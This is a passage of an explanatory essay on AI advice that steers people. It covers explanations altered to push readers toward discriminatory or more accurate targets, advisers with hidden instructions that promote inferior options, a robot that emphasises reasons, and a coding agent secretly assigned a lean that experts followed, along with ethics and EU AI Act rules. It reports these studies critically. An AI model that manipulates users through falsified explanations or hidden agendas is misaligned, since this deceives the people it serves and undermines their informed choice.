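To make an altered explanation, a computer starts with random scores and uses the model to estimate how likely a person is to make the target decision. It then adjusts the scores in small steps to raise that likelihood. The scores are still supposed to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation doesn't openly contradict it. That leaves a lot of room, as this invented example shows for a recommendation of "earns over $50,000":

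| Fact | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Education | +0.20 | −0.30 |
| Age | −0.10 | +0.25 |
| Total | +0.50 | +0.05 |

Both explanations support the recommendation, but the second gives a reader who cares about education a reason to reject it. Some altered explanations may also have broken the rule. The paper defines the penalty for breaking it as either 0 or 1, and a step like that gives the method no direction for adjusting the scores.

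The procedure does not involve the AI that made the recommendation, so anyone who controls the screen and has records of past decisions could use it. It also means that the explanations have no connection to the AI's actual reasons, even when the aim is good.

Li and Yin set targets that discriminated between groups for the harmful test. The target for the helpful test combined human and AI judgement, as in the system that selected analyses. The table compares the altered explanations with ordinary ones from LIME and SHAP.

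| Task | Harmful target | Decisions with the harmful target | Accuracy with the helpful target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men earn over $50,000, women don't | Less fair | Higher |
| Reoffending | Black defendants reoffend, white defendants don't | Less fair | Higher |
| Biased text | Democratic-leaning text is biased, Republican-leaning text isn't | Less fair | Higher |
| Toxic text | Text about white victims is toxic, text about Black victims isn't | No clear change | No clear change |

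"Less fair" means the gap between the groups' error rates grew. In the income and reoffending tasks, the gap grew for false positives, such as wrongly predicting that a defendant will reoffend. In the task on biased text, it grew for false negatives. Everyone got the same AI predictions for the same cases, so the difference can't come from the predictions.

The evidence for the helpful target is a little weaker because its participants weren't randomly assigned alongside the people who saw ordinary explanations. Li and Yin recruited them in a further round.

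Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything wrong with altered explanations. Their evidence is that altered and ordinary explanations didn't differ significantly in ratings of qualities such as transparency, usefulness and trust. Rating those qualities isn't quite the same as being asked whether something looked odd, and participants never saw the original explanation of the same case to compare with the altered one. Still, the result shows that a designer couldn't rely on user ratings to reveal the manipulation.

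Helpfulness ratings were also a poor guide to whether an AI had talked people into worse choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options for a purchase or a personal problem before and after consulting an AI. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. They moved preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in personal ones. In the financial scenarios, 87% of people rated the adviser that had only the hidden instruction as helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Adding explicit influence tactics to the hidden instruction didn't reliably make an adviser more effective. Some participants did mention, without being asked, that the adviser might have an ulterior motive.

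### A robot that stresses some reasons

In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) defend openly steering people towards an AI's preferred decision. Their approach, Nudge-XAI (XAI is short for explainable AI), changes which explanations people see or how much emphasis each one gets. It is inspired by libertarian paternalism, Sunstein's idea of guiding people to better decisions while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

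One experiment tested this with a simulated stock market. Participants started with a million virtual yen and decided each day, for 45 days, whether to buy, sell or hold. The AI gave the probabilities that the price would rise, fall or stay about the same, with reasons for each outcome. A robot could stress some of these reasons by raising its voice, swinging its arm and lighting up its eyes.

A second AI had learned a trading strategy that earned 90,000 yen in the simulation. For each day, the system predicted how much stock the participant would hold under each pattern of emphasis, and chose the pattern that would bring the participant's holding closest to the strategy's. Suppose the strategy is to hold 800,000 yen in stock. If the system predicts that a participant will hold 500,000 without emphasis and 700,000 when the robot stresses the reasons for a rise, the robot stresses those reasons.

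Fukuchi and Yamada sorted 51 participants into four groups by their trading.

| Group | People | How they traded | Rank by final assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aligned | 16 | Close to the AI's strategy | 1 |
| Cautious | 10 | Traded least | 2 |
| Delayed | 14 | Followed the strategy but sold too late | 3 |
| Contrarian | 11 | Often traded against it, especially early on | 4 |

The researchers conclude from this variety that the nudges respected people's freedom of choice. But they based this on trading records and didn't report asking participants whether they had felt free. They had also set the sorting method to produce four groups, so it would have done so however similar the participants were. And people can behave differently even under heavy pressure, if some resist it better than others.

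Fukuchi and Yamada count the variety in people's trades as autonomy, but their system is designed to bring everyone's trades as close as possible to the AI's, so by its measure that variety is a failure to guide people. They suggest stronger nudges for people who react too slowly, which would presumably reduce the variety. Freedom to disagree matters most when the AI is wrong, and they note that they couldn't test this because the AI's strategy did so well.

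### Experts and an agent with a lean

Online participants judging incomes or trading virtual shares may have few views of their own to defend. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme for its members.

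The analysis required four choices that experts could reasonably make either way. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists both options for each.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for differences in levels | Compare changes over time |
| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
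| Weight of each farm | By its production | The same for every farm |

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%, because a coin flip decided which option it favoured. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% against 14%).

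A coin flip also decided which final recommendation the agent favoured. People were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent favoured it, though this difference could be due to chance. But the options the agent favoured in the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent could therefore influence the conclusion through decisions about what to measure and how, without arguing for it.

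Most participants had not stated a position that the agent could change. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the choices, and the agent usually gave its view before they gave theirs. When they had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent disagreed, compared with about 7% if it agreed.

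The switching rate suggests that making a first decision may not protect people's independence as much as designers expect. The veterinary radiologists who decided first changed their answer in only about 5% of disagreements with an AI. But they had recorded a formal diagnosis and the AI gave them only a score, whereas these analysts had mentioned a preference in conversation and then heard arguments against it. The analysts also had little to lose by switching, since both options were defensible.

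Afterwards, participants remembered most of their choices correctly, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Professionals can fail to notice this kind of influence even without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the prices on property listings. Estate agents anchored on the prices as heavily as students did but, unlike the students, largely denied it.

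People can repeat an argument because it convinced them, so repetition isn't proof of thoughtless deference. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. Either way, participants didn't know that the agent's preference came from a coin flip. An expert colleague's preference is some evidence about which option is better, but the agent's wasn't, because the agent would have argued just as readily for the other option.

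The trial probably exaggerates what happens in ordinary use, since the agent had instructions to take sides. KIberblick lists other limits: the trial used only one task and synthetic data, the participants were new to agriculture, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started.

But agents also favor certain options without being told to. When the researchers assigned an agent no preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use that agent and have an independent 86% chance of following it on each of the four analytical choices, about 55% of them will make all four choices the same way. If the teams flipped coins instead, only about 6% would make that combination of choices. A reader who saw half the teams agree might mistake this for a consensus among experts.

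The agent also seems to have prevented many mistakes. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the same research, says that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% done with it. The researchers didn't assign people at random to work with or without the agent, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Still, an agent can plausibly reduce errors while also making judgement calls for people.

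### When no advice is wrong

None of the measures of overreliance can describe what happened to these experts, because they all require a correct answer, and there isn't one when both options are defensible. If an analyst follows the agent on all four choices, there are no cases of wrong advice to count, so the rate of following wrong advice is undefined. The break-even rule also fails, because it requires the AI's accuracy, which can't be calculated without correct answers.

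Researchers can still measure influence by randomly varying what the agent favours, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did. But a 72-point effect doesn't show by itself that people relied on the agent too much. Whether they did depends on what they should have been doing instead. Almost any large effect is a problem if a signature on a report is supposed to certify independent judgement, but if the client only wants a competent analysis, it may not matter who chose the measure of productivity.

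Another possible standard is whether the advice fits the person's own values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose between AI advisers that matched their decisions and advisers that matched their reasoning. They chose the advisers that matched their reasoning about 10 percentage points more often in one part of the experiment, but this preference largely disappeared in the next part, which used different tasks. They also declined AI help more often as its role grew, from 12% of cases when it would only be consulted to 27% when it would write a draft and 38% when it would act for them. So people seem to care about an AI's reasons as well as its answers, but not consistently enough for a designer to infer their values from one set of choices.

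### Is it acceptable to steer people?

The usual defence of nudges starts from the fact that nobody can present a choice neutrally. Thaler and Sunstein argue in *Nudge* that designers influence people whether they mean to or not, so they may as well do it for people's benefit. The argument applies readily to AI advice, because a recommendation has to appear before or after the person has thought about the case, and an explanation has to put some fact first. The uninstructed agent kept choosing the same options, which shows that a bias doesn't go away when designers leave it alone.

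Some influence is therefore unavoidable, but that doesn't make every kind acceptable. LIME and SHAP may influence people too, but they estimate the AI's reasons regardless of what the reader will do. Li and Yin's procedure chooses an explanation only for its effect on the reader. A designer can avoid choosing explanations that way, even if no explanation is neutral.

Defenders also point out that a nudge leaves people free to refuse. Fukuchi and Yamada rely on this argument, and Ganapini and colleagues say nudges preserve a degree of freedom because people can opt out fairly easily. They also cite Sunstein's finding that most people accept nudges that serve values they share, such as health and privacy.

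The main objection is that the option to refuse is worth little to someone who doesn't know they are being influenced. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that influence other than rational persuasion reduces people's control over their own deliberation, even if every option stays open. Ganapini and colleagues partly agree. They say nudges aimed at fast, automatic thinking do little for autonomous choice, and call for extreme care when nudging children or other protected groups.

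By this standard, altered explanations are worse than ordinary nudges, because they mislead people who are trying to deliberate. A person who reads the scores carefully is still reasoning from false information about the AI, even if the alteration makes the decision more accurate. People who object to deception on principle would therefore reject Li and Yin's helpful explanations along with the harmful ones, while those who care only about results would accept the helpful ones, at least until users found out and stopped trusting explanations.

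The leaning agent is a harder case. It used honest arguments, which Hausman and Welch allow, and a lawyer or a salesperson also argues for one side. But people know that a lawyer has a client. The participants had no reason to think that the agent had been assigned a side, and therefore no reason to ask for the other side's best argument.

### Disclosure and goals that users set

Telling people about a nudge would answer part of the objection, and the evidence suggests that the nudge can still work. De Ridder's review of ordinary nudges found that their effects don't depend on whether they are transparent, so designers can be honest without losing the effect. Critics may find this less reassuring, because if people behave the same way after a disclosure, they may know about the nudge but have no more control over how it affects them.

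More specific warnings can weaken an AI's influence. People followed a chatbot's steering less often when Poonsiriwong and colleagues warned them as it happened. Unlike a general notice that "this system may influence you", a warning about a particular suggestion identifies what to reconsider. But someone must first detect the steering, and a designer who intends to mislead people won't provide the warning. The experts' trial can't show how much disclosure would have helped, because nobody told the participants about the coin flips while they worked.

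Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. The Washington study offers some support for the first idea, since people gave an extreme result less weight when they saw alternative analyses beside it. Turner recommends adding similar instructions to the file that tells a coding agent how to behave, so that the agent states its choices and explains why a competent analyst might choose differently.

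Users could also set the goals themselves. Ganapini and colleagues treat values such as decision quality, speed, learning and privacy as settings whose priorities can change over time. This would best answer the objection if the person being nudged controlled the settings. In a hospital or a court, the employer would probably control them, and a doctor might not share the employer's preference for speed.

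Even users who control the settings may not get what they want. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped design AI agents to represent their views. How well the agents matched the people they represented varied by person and scenario, and the agents' answers were more alike than the people's. The paper also suggests that helping to design an agent may lead people to trust it too much.

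An agent that does adopt its user's outlook creates a different problem, because that outlook can bias its analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents assigned opposing beliefs analysed the same data. They reported different and often opposite conclusions, partly because they tended to select final analyses that suited their beliefs. A researcher who tells an agent what they expect to find may therefore keep control of the analysis but get results that elaborate on their own prejudice.

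### What the EU AI Act requires

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. The technique must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

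Explanations altered to make officials treat Black defendants more harshly could well meet these conditions, because the harm can fall on someone other than the person deceived. Explanations altered to improve accuracy probably wouldn't, even though they are just as false. The ban would be hard to apply to an agent that argues honestly for one of two defensible methods.

A separate provision requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of automation bias. High-risk systems include many of those used in areas such as employment and law enforcement. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

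Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite their training. The provision also works poorly for judgement calls. An overseer who watches for automation bias will look for errors that people have let through, but an analysis that uses yield per hectare because the agent preferred that measure contains no error.
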